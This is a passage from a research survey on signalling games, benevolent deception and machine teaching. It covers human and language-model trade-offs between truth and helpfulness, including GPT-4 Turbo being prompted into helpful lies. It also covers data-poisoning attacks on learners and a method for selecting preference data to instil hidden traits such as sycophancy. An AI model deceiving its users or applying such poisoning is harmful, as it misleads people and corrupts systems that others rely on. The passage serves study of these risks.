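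In the first experiment, participants chose freely among 30 statements, each pairing one of six features with one of five values. In the second, they saw one statement that was either false but useful or true but unhelpful, and used a slider to show whether they would say it or stay silent. Some participants received instructions that stressed truth, some received instructions that stressed the tourists' choices, and the rest received neither. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, documentation for a computer formalisation of the model, lists the fitted weights.

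| Instructions | λ, free choice | λ, say it or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Stress truth | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Stress the tourist's choice | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Sumers and colleagues conclude that people value both truth and usefulness, and make graded trade-offs when the two conflict. λ shifted in the expected direction when the instructions changed, which suggests that it measures something real. But without special instructions it was 0.55 in one task and 0.75 in the other, so it doesn't seem to be fixed across conversations.

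### Language models as tour guides

In 2024, Liu, Sumers and colleagues gave the same tasks to seven language models, all since superseded. They tested two of the models before and after training on human preferences, and in the free-choice task this training made both more truthful and more helpful. Mixtral's share of true statements, for example, rose from 63% to 91%, and its share of helpful statements from 61% to 72%.

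When asked to write out its reasoning first, the trained version of Mixtral became more helpful (83%), but its share of true statements fell to 57%. The share of its lies that would help the tourist rose from 48% to 81%. Its reasoning focused on getting the tourist to the best mushroom. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo told the truth essentially every time and were helpful about 90% of the time, so the task seldom required a lie.

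The second task forced a choice between truth and usefulness. With reasoning and no special instructions, GPT-4 Turbo had a λ of 0.06, far below the 0.75 for people. Its λ rose to 0.75 when the researchers told it that its job was to ensure tourists chose tasty mushrooms and that it was allowed to lie. The model behaved similarly when it played an estate agent or a waiter. A few sentences of instruction could therefore move it from refusing most helpful lies to weighing truth and usefulness roughly as people do by default.

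### When a lie helps

A lie can't help a receiver who knows the true state, wants what the sender wants and chooses well, because that receiver will already take the best action. A well-meant lie can improve the result only if the receiver would choose badly even when well informed, the sender has no true message that is informative enough, or the sender judges the result by a standard that the receiver doesn't share. The exaggeration about spots depends on the first condition, and the choice between a given falsehood and silence depends on the second.

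"Useful" can mean several things. Jiang (2024), in *A Relevance-based Decision-making Model of Human Sparse, Overloaded, and Indirect Communication*, defines the relevance of a sender's belief as the positive difference it can make to the receiver's well-being. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* measures only how much the receiver's beliefs change, regardless of the truth, so a convincing lie can be as relevant as an honest answer.

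Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, study deception in traffic, where lives may be at stake. An EHMI, or external human–machine interface, is a display on the outside of an automated vehicle that shows other road users what the vehicle intends to do. In their signalling game, an automated car is going straight through a junction while a human driver wants to turn left across its path. The car can display that it will go first or yield, and then do either.

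They fitted the game's payoffs to 484 such encounters, filmed from the air at a junction in Shanghai, and calculated that a lie would have made 40 of them (8.3%) safer. In 28 of these, the car signals that it will yield and then goes first, but only if the model predicts that the driver will give way regardless. The driver brakes harder to pass behind a car that seems to be slowing, which leaves more time between the two vehicles. In the other 12, the car signals that it will go first and then yields. The model predicts that the driver will go anyway, and the lie makes the driver hurry.

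The calculated benefits are modest. In encounters where the vehicles would have crossed within three seconds of each other, the average gap grew from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the car went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the driver did. Because the model predicted the two vehicles' strategies correctly in only 83.3% of encounters, a car that relied on it could signal that it would yield and then drive into the path of someone who trusted the signal.

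In a virtual-reality test, 12 people who didn't know that the display might show false information left an average gap of 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that was sometimes false. Liu and colleagues point to six of the 12, whose average gap rose from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the sometimes false one. But the overall averages imply that the other six's average gap fell from about 3.62 seconds to 3.21. With so few people, these changes could easily be due to chance, with no real effect.

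Another 12 people were warned that the display might give false information. After the session in which all its information was true, they rated their trust in it at 5.2 out of 10, compared with 8.3 in the unwarned group. They also took longer to get through the junction than they did with no display, though their safety did not suffer. The possibility of well-meant false information had made the display less useful even when it was accurate. The unwarned group's trust hardly changed after the session with false information (8.1), so they probably didn't notice any.

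It is also doubtful whether the lies are benevolent by the driver's own standard. In one simulated encounter, the deceived driver brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 1.5, and the gap grows from 2.7 to 3.4 seconds. A driver in a hurry might well have preferred the smaller gap. The deception gives the driver a less accurate belief but a better outcome by the designers' measure. Whether it also leads to a better decision depends on how much the driver values time and comfort. Liu and colleagues say they do not advocate deception, and conclude that the car should disclose its real intention.

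### Can the weights be recovered?

It is hard to infer an editor's motive from a single message. Suppose an editor gives a weight of 1 to information, between about 1.2 and 2.9 to the writer's feelings, and none to the writer's decision. This editor's best message is "It needs some revision", which an editor who cares only about the decision would also choose. Seeing remarks about other manuscripts would help distinguish the two. Both would call a four-star manuscript brilliant, but the decision-minded editor would say that a three-star one needed some revision, while the other would write the full report, which is more informative and leaves the writer expecting 2.93 stars instead of 2.50.

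Some tasks cannot distinguish between senders' motives, no matter how many times people play them. In Lewis's game, one action is right and the others earn nothing. In the 2021 simulations of this game, senders who cared about beliefs, actions or payoffs all behaved identically. The mushroom game can distinguish these motives because every mushroom has some value.

λ does not measure honesty directly, so a higher value does not always mean more false statements. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 had a higher λ than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the free-choice task (0.35 against 0.15), yet it almost never made false statements, while 2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's statements were false. When a true and useful message is available, λ depends largely on which truths a sender chooses, and fitting it also requires estimating how erratic those choices are. In the second task, telling GPT-4 Turbo to say only true things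 raised the truthful share of the statements it endorsed from 94% to 99%, but also raised λ from 0.06 to 0.20.

The weights also depend on which terms the modeller includes. Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people what Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. When she wanted to be both, people favoured remarks such as "It wasn't terrible" for a terrible poem, and the weight on feelings was 0.46 in a model with only information and feelings. Adding the term for the impression Ann makes cut that weight to 0.11, and the new term took 0.54. The two models therefore give very different estimates of how much the speakers cared about Bob's feelings.

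The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, but a version with no term for feelings explained 96%, so fit alone could not settle which model was right. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared the models by Bayes factors, which penalise a model for being able to fit many other possible results. These favoured the full model by a factor of at least 50,000. They had developed the model's terms through earlier experiments, then registered the models and the analysis before collecting these data.

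That precaution matters because a modeller who can add terms freely can explain any message afterwards. With fixed terms, the model rules some messages out. Suppose the editor could also say just "I've read it", which leaves the writer's beliefs unchanged. Like "It needs some revision", this message carries no penalty, leaves the writer expecting 2.5 stars and leads the writer to revise. But it gives less information, so it can never be the best message for an editor who puts any positive weight on information. If such an editor kept saying it, that would be evidence against the model, unless the modeller then added a term for a dislike of giving opinions.

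## Teaching and poisoning a machine learner, 2015 to 2026

If the receiver is a learning algorithm and the message is its training data, a sender who knows the algorithm can calculate its response instead of guessing. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, posed the problem of finding the best training set for teaching a given algorithm a target, meaning what the sender wants it to learn. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, explain why a sender who already knows the target still needs data. A geologist can't put a rule for classifying rocks straight into a student's mind, but can choose which rocks to show the student.

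They write the problem on two levels:

choose D to minimise Risk(θ̂) + η × Cost(D), where θ̂ = Learn(D).

D is the training data and θ̂ is what the learner infers from it. Risk measures how far θ̂ is from the teacher's target, Cost is often the number of examples, and η is the weight on Cost. Learn is usually an optimisation too, such as finding the rule that best fits the data. The teacher solves the outer problem by predicting how the learner will solve the inner one.

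Suppose the learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Items at or above it are positive and the rest are negative. To get within 0.001 of the threshold, the learner needs about 1,000 random examples. It needs only about 10 if it can choose which items to have labeled, because each label halves the remaining range. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, however precise the answer has to be. If the learner guesses the midpoint between its highest negative example and its lowest positive one, a negative example at 0.49 and a positive one at 0.51 teach it a threshold of exactly 0.5.

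Sometimes the best example for teaching a learner has a false label. Ridge regression fits a line while pulling its slope towards zero. From one example (x, y), a ridge learner fitting a line through the origin gets a slope of xy/(x² + r), where r is the strength of the pull. If r is 1 and the true slope is 1, the accurate example (1, 1) gives a slope of 0.5, while the inaccurate example (1, 2) gives exactly 1. An honest teacher could reach 0.99 with the extreme example (10, 10), but no single accurate example gives 1, so the teacher who lies by showing (1, 2) produces the more accurate learner.

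### The attacker's target

The target in the two-level problem need not be true. In *data poisoning*, an attacker alters training data so that the learner learns a rule that suits the attacker. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) formulates this as the same problem, with "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker". The cost term now measures how much the attacker changes the original data, since small changes are harder to detect. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which they admit is a strong assumption, and that the learner doesn't know about the changes.

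One of their attacks hides a warming trend. A straight line fitted to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000 falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants a line that doesn't fall. If Cost is the sum of the absolute changes, the attack with the lowest Cost alters a single year, for instance by adding about 172 days to the figure for 2000. If Cost is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack spreads small changes across the record, from 5 days fewer in 1900 to 5 more in 2000. The second attack alters more days in total (about 255), but no single year looks suspicious.

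Mei and Zhu also made wine quality seem to depend only on alcohol, and made a spam filter ignore the word "credit". These attacks scored 370 and 232 on their measures of effort, compared with 515 and 390 for simpler methods that achieved the same results.

The two-level problem can represent an attacker who aims for a particular falsehood, which the helpfulness exponent could not. Risk can also represent other goals, such as the prosecutor's wish for a conviction. Zhu and colleagues classify applications from "angelic" to "adversarial" by the teacher's intention, but the equations are the same for all of them. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) likewise treats machine teaching as a way to have the most influence for the least effort, whatever the teacher intends.

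### Misleading with correct labels

An attacker that has to label every example correctly can mislead the learner too. Suppose the threshold is still 0.5, and the attacker shows a negative example at 0.49 and a positive one at 1.0. The learner guesses the midpoint, 0.745, and will misclassify almost a quarter of items if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1. By choosing correctly labelled pairs, the attacker can move the guess to anywhere from 0.25 to just under 0.75. With false labels it could move the guess almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so requiring correct labels limits the damage.

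The two examples still rule out every threshold up to 0.49, so a learner that had considered all thresholds equally likely would gain 0.97 bits of information. But its best single guess would move from 0.5, which happened to be right, to 0.745. The treasury's best guess also got worse when the official truthfully called a project's cost "high".

A learner that considers how the examples were chosen can do much better. Suppose it knows that the sender labels correctly and wants the guess to be as high as possible. That sender would show the highest negative example available, so the threshold is probably just above 0.49. Buyers reasoned in the same way about sellers who showed no certificate. A learner that wrongly expects help would become more confident in 0.745, because a helpful teacher who knew the midpoint rule would centre the pair on the threshold. As Zhu and colleagues note, most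 work on machine teaching assumes a learner that makes neither inference and treats its data as a random sample.

Selecting data can also change the behaviour of language models. Developers often train these models on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues for picking pairs from an existing collection to instil a hidden trait. Each pair's score, before an adjustment for length, is

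[log p(better | trait) − log p(worse | trait)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)].

Here p is a model's probability of writing the reply, and "trait" means that the model has first received an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic." If the instruction raises the odds of the better reply over the worse one from 2:1 to 8:1, the pair scores log 4. Training on the highest-scoring pairs strengthened the trait more than training on random pairs did, and the effect carried over to different student models. The selection adds no new replies, false or otherwise. However, the paper's method could recover descriptions of the trait from the selected data.

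In a related effect called *subliminal learning*, a model that has been told to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes becomes obsessed with cats too. The first model need not choose the numbers to influence anyone. The effect may not be general, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

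### Learners that reason about the teacher

In machine teaching, the teacher reasons about the learner, but the learner usually doesn't reason about the teacher. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) analysed the case where each reasons about the other in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*. Their equations are those of the teaching model with α = 1. If all hypotheses are equally likely and the teacher has no prior preference among the data, solving the equations amounts to repeatedly rescaling a table.

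Suppose there are several apples and at least one is red. In the table below, 1 means the statement is true and 0 means it is false.

| Statement | Only some are red | All are red |
|---|---|---|
| "Some are red" | 1 | 1 |
| "All are red" | 0 | 1 |

The learner divides each row by its total, so "some" gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 and "all" gives the second hypothesis a probability of 1. The teacher then divides each column by its total. This makes the first column (1, 0) and changes the second from (1/2, 1) to (1/3, 2/3), so a teacher who sees that all the apples are red says "all" two thirds of the time. In the next round, the learner's row for "some" becomes (3/4, 1/4) and the teacher's second column becomes (1/5, 4/5). After k rounds, a learner who hears "some" gives "all are red" a probability of 1/(2k). This approaches zero as k grows, so in the limit "some" means "not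 all". Mathematicians call this procedure *Sinkhorn scaling*.

Yang and colleagues measure effectiveness by the average probability that the learner gives to the hypothesis the teacher had in mind. This is 2k/(2k + 1) after k rounds, so it is 2/3 after the first round and approaches 1. They call its limit the *cooperative index* and prove that for a square table the index is 1 only if there is exactly one way to match every hypothesis with a different statement that is true of it. If both statements were true of both hypotheses, there would be two ways. Scaling would then leave every entry at 1/2, and the teacher and learner would have to settle on a code, as in Lewis's game.

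Machine teaching can be improved if the teacher and learner reason about each other. Suppose a threshold is 1, 2 or 3, and the teacher can show only a negative example at 0 and one positive example at 1, 2 or 3. A literal learner that sees a positive example at 3 considers all three thresholds equally likely. With the best machine teacher, this learner therefore assigns the correct threshold an average probability of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 ≈ 0.611. With full cooperation, the average rises to 1, because the learner infers that the teacher would have shown a lower positive example if there had been one.

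A sender can exploit that inference. If all the apples are red and the sender doesn't want the learner to know, it can truthfully say that some are red.

| Rounds of reasoning | Effectiveness with a cooperative teacher | Learner's probability for the truth after a misleading "some" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 |

Both senders become more effective the more the learner reasons on the assumption that the sender is helping. The effectiveness measure doesn't reflect the harm. If the sender says "some" whatever the colours, the average probability the learner assigns to the truth is 0.5 after any number of rounds, because gains when only some apples are red cancel losses when all are. The logarithmic score does reflect the harm, and becomes infinitely bad as the number of rounds grows without limit.

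### Communication as moving earth

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, connected this scaling to a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, of how to move a pile of earth into a new shape with the least effort. In their version, the piles consist of probability, one spread over the hypotheses and the other over the data. A *transport plan* specifies how much of each hypothesis's probability goes to each datum. The teacher's cost for using a datum is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner would then give to the truth, plus any expense of using that datum. This is the Rational Speech Act utility with its sign reversed. *Entropic optimal transport* finds the plan that minimises

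expected cost − (1/λ) × entropy of the plan.

The entropy term favors plans that spread probability widely, and a larger λ makes the choice greedier. Raising each entry of the table to the power λ and then applying Sinkhorn scaling gives the best plan, so λ acts as a positive helpfulness exponent.

Wang and colleagues show that earlier models differ mainly in λ and in the number of rounds of scaling. Cooperative inference sets λ = 1 and repeats the scaling until the numbers stop changing. Rational Speech Act models use one or two rounds, with λ fitted to data. Machine teaching uses one round and then picks the best datum.

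The transport view also shows why "some" ends up meaning "not all". The theory fixes how often the teacher uses each statement, here half the time. Because "all are red" is true only of the second hypothesis, the only possible transport plan assigns all of that hypothesis's probability to "all are red" and all of the first's to "some". If the teacher had to say "some" 60% of the time instead, a learner who heard it would still give the second hypothesis a probability of 1/6.

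In practice, a teacher and learner never have exactly the same table. Wang and colleagues prove that small differences between their tables or priors lead to small differences between their plans, but a large λ magnifies the differences. Suppose the teacher gives each of two statements a weight of 0.51 for its own hypothesis and 0.49 for the other, while the learner has the two weights swapped. At λ = 1 effectiveness is about 0.50 with or without this disagreement. At λ = 40 the disagreement lowers effectiveness from 0.72 to 0.28, and as λ goes to infinity, from 1 to 0. A greedy teacher that is trying to help can therefore leave the learner certain of the wrong answer every time.

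This exaggeration comes from raising the table's entries to the power λ, not from scaling itself. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) shows that scaling preserves the table's *cross-ratios*. In a two-by-two table, the cross-ratio is the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other.

Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto, in *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication*, go further by letting each side be unsure of the other. They prove that when the two sides share a table and priors, as in Wang and colleagues' theory, the teacher's and learner's problems reduce to one, so there is "effectively only one agent". In their generalisation, each side has a set of plans it might adopt, given what it knows about the other. The two sides look for the pair of plans with the lowest joint cost, which includes a penalty for disagreement. The sides can agree completely if their sets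 overlap, but otherwise only approximately. Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee communication, because at one setting of the weights any shared plan has the minimum cost, including one that conveys nothing, much as in a babbling equilibrium.

### When the aims differ

The two-level problem survives a conflict of interest, because the teacher and the learner have separate objectives from the start. However, its learner is usually naive. Cooperative inference has a learner that reasons about the teacher, but it assumes a shared goal. Hao and colleagues relax the assumption of shared knowledge while keeping a single joint cost. *Generalized Belief Transport* loosens the transport constraints so that ordinary Bayesian inference and classification become special cases too, but none of its named cases has a hostile sender. Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, give each agent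 its own utility and a model of its partner's mind, which could represent a conflict, but they also assume cooperation. (This is Song-Chun Zhu, not the Xiaojin Zhu of machine teaching.)

Wang and colleagues' robustness result covers small differences in knowledge but not differences in aims, so it doesn't fill the gap. A sender who always says "some", whatever the colours, also breaks the rule that the teacher uses each statement half the time.

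The theory requires λ to be positive, but one could try making it negative. Suppose each of two statements has a weight of 0.9 for its own hypothesis and 0.1 for the other. Effectiveness is 0.82 when both sides use λ = 1, 0.18 when only the sender switches to −1, and 0.82 again when the learner switches too. Similarly, the defecting watchman's reports became useful once the militia knew his record.

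A sender with opposed aims would then change the code again, so the lasting effect of a conflict depends on the equilibrium. Suppose the sender in the apples example can't lie. If it always wants the learner to believe that all the apples are red, it will say so whenever that is true. The learner can then take "some" to mean "not all", and effectiveness is 1, as it was under cooperation. If the sender always wants the learner to believe that not all are red, it will say "some" every time. A learner that knows this stays at 50–50, and effectiveness falls to 0.5. Whether the cooperative result survives a conflict of interest therefore depends on which belief the sender wants to produce, even when the statements and their truth conditions are the same.

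Zhu and colleagues suggest modelling attacker and learner as players in a repeated game, where the learner anticipates future attacks. This would combine the separate objectives of machine teaching with a learner that reasons about the sender.

### Teachers with an out-of-date model

A teacher with the right aims can still misjudge the learner. The ridge teacher chose the example (1, 2) to teach a slope of 1 to a learner with r = 1. If r is really 2, the learner infers a slope of 2/3. A learner that is given the teacher's assumed r can work out the intended slope and recover it by treating the example as (1, 3).

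*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni 2027, circulated in 2026 ahead of a conference) studies errors that build up when several people teach the same learner. For example, one member of a household teaches a robot where the cutlery goes, and another later corrects the position of the mug. The first then teaches the mug's position again, unaware that the robot already knows it. Mirenzi and Admoni call the gap between a learner's beliefs and a teacher's model of them *teacher-model drift*, and measure it in bits using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

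The threshold learner illustrates their accounting. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the learner initially considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. While the first teacher is away, a second shows a positive example at 0.25. The learner's range shrinks to a quarter of its size, a gain of 2 bits. The first teacher's model doesn't include this gain, so its drift rises by 2 bits. The first teacher then shows the same example, expecting to deliver 2 bits, but delivers none, and drift returns to zero. If the learner had first said that the threshold was no higher than 0.25, the teacher could have shown a negative example at 0.1875 and delivered 2 more bits. In this idealised setting, a lesson always delivers at least the number of bits the teacher expects minus the drift.

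Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers taking turns to teach a learner preferences that depended on 10 to 30 features. Teachers with a perfect model of the learner needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a set standard. When the teachers' models drifted from the learner's actual beliefs, this rose to 1.1, still below the 1.6 needed by a learner that chose its own questions. Such a learner can expect at most 1 bit per answer, because it doesn't know which answer it will get. Drift added less teaching time when the learner told each returning teacher whatever would correct the largest part of that teacher's error about it. Teaching then took 0.95 rounds per feature, which removed about half of the increase caused by drift. Statements that only summarised the learner's average belief did not help with 20 or more features.

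The benefits were smaller with human teachers. In an experiment with 101 people who took turns with a hidden simulated teacher, the targeted statements improved the robot's final knowledge by 0.30 standard deviations compared with no statements, and by 0.24 compared with summaries. Taken alone, the participants' own lessons achieved more with targeted statements than with none, but not detectably more than with summaries.

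In the idealised setting, drift can make a true lesson useless, but it can't make the learner rule out the truth. The learner can still end up with a worse guess, as it did after the examples at 0.49 and 1.0. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that a correct lesson may eliminate many possibilities and leave the remaining ones further from the truth on average.

An out-of-date model would hinder an attacker too. An attacker who wanted the ridge learner to infer a slope of 1, and made the same mistake about r, would also produce a slope of 2/3. A learner therefore has reason to tell a friendly teacher what it already knows and hide it from a hostile one, so it has to judge the sender's aims before deciding what to reveal.

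## Lying, deception and damage told apart, 2019 to 2026

In machine teaching, a learner's rule can become more accurate because of a false label, or less accurate because of correct ones. The truth of a message, its effect on beliefs and its effect on decisions therefore need separate names. In 2019, Sobel defined lying, deception and damage for any game with an informed sender and a receiver.

A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. A *deceptive* message leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. A *damaging* message leads the receiver to a worse decision than another available message would have. Whether a message is a lie depends only on the sender's beliefs and the language. Whether it is deceptive depends on how the receiver interprets it, and whether it is damaging also depends on what the receiver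 wants. None of the formal definitions refers to the sender's gain or intention.

### One house sale

The seller in the earlier example calls every large house "spacious", along with half of the small ones, and there are as many small houses as large ones. Suppose everyone agrees that "spacious" means large. Sobel uses as an example a game by Kristóf Madarász in which a sender gains from making a favourable claim but incurs a larger penalty if the receiver checks and finds it false. Suppose the seller earns 1 from each claim and incurs a penalty of 2 for each one that a survey shows to be false.

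A buyer wants to offer 1 for a large house and 0 for a small one, and loses the squared error of the offer plus the cost of any survey. After hearing "spacious", a buyer without a survey should offer 2/3, with an expected loss of 2/9, so buyers commission a survey if it costs less than 2/9. If half of them can get one that cheaply, a false claim earns the seller 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 on average, the same as admitting the house is small. The seller then has no reason to lie more or less often, so the seller's and buyers' habits form an equilibrium.

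When the seller calls a small house spacious, the claim is a lie. It is also deceptive, because the buyer, who knows the seller's habits, correctly gives "small" a probability of 1/3, whereas an admission would have raised that to 1. The claim is damaging because a buyer without a survey offers 2/3 and loses 0.44 instead of nothing. A buyer with a survey has paid for information that an honest seller would have given for free.

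The formal test for deception compares the beliefs μ that two messages produce. Message m is deceptive in state θ if there is another message n that gives θ some probability, and

μ(·|m) = p × μ(·|n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ gives the true state no probability. The receiver ends up with the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with something entirely false. For the small house, the beliefs after "spacious" are one third of the beliefs after "small" plus two thirds of a certainty that the house is large.

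### Lies that fool nobody, and truths that do

If every seller adds one to the true number of rooms and every buyer subtracts one, all the descriptions are lies, but every buyer learns the true number. Sobel calls such fully discounted exaggeration "puffery" and proves that no message is deceptive in an equilibrium where the receiver always learns the state.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* quotes an executive who wonders whether a lie that everybody knows about is really a lie. By these definitions it is, but whether it deceives depends on what everybody knows. Buyers who know how much to subtract can correct for the lie, but those who know only that the seller lies about half the small houses can still be deceived, because they can't tell which half.

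Counting lies is therefore a poor way to measure how much a receiver learns. The budget official and the treasury could shuffle the names of their three categories so that every statement became false, and every budget would stay the same.

True statements can deceive if the receiver draws the wrong conclusion from them. In Sobel's 1985 model, a sender who wants to harm the receiver begins by telling the truth. Each accurate report makes the receiver more confident that the sender is a friend, and the sender later exploits this confidence. Messages with no accepted meaning, such as a large poker bet or a military feint, can deceive but can't be lies.

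A receiver who ignores every message can't be deceived, however wrong its beliefs are, because no other message would have improved them. An uninformative equilibrium may therefore contain many lies, but it involves no deception or damage. The sender can also always avoid deceiving by choosing the message that leads the receiver to assign the truth the highest probability. Sobel regards both properties as essential to any definition of deception.

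The definition of a lie has some experimental support. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three mattered, but the four stories that people most often called lies were those in which the speaker thought the statement false.

A speaker can be mistaken, so a lie can turn out to be true. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, call this an erroneous lie and illustrate it with a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo is protecting his comrade Ramon, whom he believes to be at his family's house. He first tells his interrogators that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and keeps Ramon safe. He then names the cemetery, where Ramon happens to be, and the interrogators find Ramon and kill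 him. By Sobel's definitions, the second lie neither deceives nor damages the interrogators, because they learn what they wanted to know. It harms Ramon, but the definition of damage leaves out third parties. Counting only harm to receivers would therefore favour the second lie, whereas Icard and colleagues find that a theory judging by actual outcomes permits only the first.

### When deception has to do damage

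If there are only two states, a receiver who responds sensibly to its beliefs can never gain from being deceived about which one is true. With three or more, whether it can gain depends on the decision it faces. Suppose a car has a faulty clutch, and a mechanic could give a report that would leave the driver with probabilities of 0.5 for the clutch, 0.25 for the battery and 0.25 for the brakes. The mechanic instead gives a report that lowers the probability for the clutch to 0.4. The effect on the driver depends on how much of the other 0.1 goes to the battery and how much to the brakes.

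| Clutch, battery, brakes | Who could do better than with 0.5, 0.25, 0.25? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | Some drivers who must choose one repair | Not deceptive |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | No such driver, but some with other options | Deceptive |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Nobody | Strongly deceptive |

In the first row, a driver might value the right repair at 1 if the fault is in the clutch, 0.5 if it is in the battery and 3 if it is in the brakes. With the better report, this driver would have repaired the brakes, because that repair has an expected value of 0.75 (0.25 × 3), against 0.5 for the clutch. With the worse report, the expected values are 0.3 for the brakes and 0.4 for the clutch, so the driver repairs the clutch, which is the right repair.

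The second row rules this out, because the clutch has become less likely relative to the battery and no more likely relative to the brakes. Sobel proves that a deceptive message never helps a receiver who has one right action for each state and gets nothing from any other action. It can help if the garage offers only a combined job on the clutch and battery, worth 1 if either is faulty and −3.5 if the brakes are. With the better report, the driver expects a payoff of −0.125 from the job and declines it. With the deceptive report, the driver expects 0.1 and correctly accepts.

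In the third row, probability moves from the truth to the false states in their existing proportions. The better beliefs then lie on a straight line between the worse ones and certainty of the truth. Sobel calls this *strong deception* and proves that it can't help any receiver who chooses the best action given its beliefs. It harms the receiver whenever the two messages lead to different best actions. Strong deception is rare, however, because three sets of beliefs seldom fall on one line.

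All three rows get the same logarithmic score, because each gives the truth a probability of 0.4. The first row is the least accurate by the Brier score, although it is the only one that isn't deceptive under Sobel's test. A definition that guarantees harm therefore can't rely on a simple measure of accuracy without also specifying something about the decision.

Sobel (2023), in *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, develops this into several definitions of deception, each matched to the receivers that such deception harms. If a shopper is choosing which product to buy, the 2019 test is the right one. If the shopper is deciding whether to buy a single product, only the total probability that it is acceptable matters. If the decision is how much to buy, a message is deceptive when it exaggerates and a more moderate exaggeration was available. For receivers with logarithmic payoffs,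 such as Kelly's gambler, a message is deceptive if another message would have given the truth a higher probability. This last definition covers all three rows.

The United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive only if it misleads consumers who act reasonably and has a material effect on them. Sobel's definition of deception doesn't require a material effect, which his definition of damage covers instead. In one of his examples, Kellogg's advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The company had a study to support this, but half of the children in it showed no improvement. The FTC argued that the claim was misleading though not literally false. Kellogg's could have given a fuller account of the study, and the likely damage was that parents bought too much cereal.

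A message can be damaging without being deceptive. The budget official who truthfully calls a project that needs 0.48 "high" leads the treasury to spend 0.733. If the official had falsely chosen the middle category, the treasury would have spent 0.300, which is closer to what the project needs. The true message is damaging because a lie would have led to a better budget. It isn't deceptive, because after either of the other two messages the treasury would have given the true figure no probability. In a game where both sides want the same thing, no equilibrium message is damaging, because the sender would have chosen any message that led to a better outcome.

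### Another message or the prior

Under Sobel's baseline, the signal shared by terrestrial and amphibious females in Skyrms's game is not deceptive, though Skyrms says it is. When an amphibious female sends it, the male gives her true type a probability of 1/2. Her only other signal, which means "aquatic", would have lowered this probability to 0. If she also had a signal that the male would take to mean "amphibious", the shared signal would be deceptive, even if she sent it just as often and it had the same effect on the male.

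Skyrms judges beliefs against the prior and payoffs against full disclosure. Fallis and Lewis also use the prior, but look at overall accuracy. Sobel judges both beliefs and decisions against what another message would have produced. Several verdicts below come from applying these definitions to cases their authors didn't discuss.

| Message | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|
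| Shared signal from an amphibious female, nothing more specific available | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| The same, when the male would believe an "amphibious" signal | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
| "Terrestrial" from an amphibious female, 7/9 code | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Silence from a seller hiding proof that a car is of the lowest quality | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |
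| Mating flash from a predatory firefly at equilibrium | Deceptive | Not deceptive at first | Not deceptive if it can only flash or stay dark |

Sobel has two objections to using the prior. A jury might take any answer from a defendant, including silence, as a sign of guilt. An innocent defendant then can't avoid making the jury's beliefs less accurate, so every possible answer would be misleading if measured against the prior. None would be misleading if measured against the other answers the defendant could give, and the fault lies with the jury. This kind of case can arise only out of equilibrium, because a jury that applied Bayes' rule to the defendant's real strategy could not treat every answer as evidence of guilt.

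In the more ordinary case of the silent car seller, the buyer learns something from the silence, but less than the hidden certificate would have shown. Under Sobel's baseline, the seller is responsible for that difference, as under the FTC's policy that omitting information can be deceptive.

The drawback is that withholding is no longer distinguished from deceiving. Anyone who could prove something and doesn't counts as deceptive, including a shopkeeper who doesn't disclose what the stock cost. Fallis and Lewis point out that most philosophers would call this keeping someone in the dark rather than deceiving them. Whether someone counts as deceptive also depends on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends. Those interpretations are hard to observe, whereas a prior can at least be estimated from how often each state occurs.

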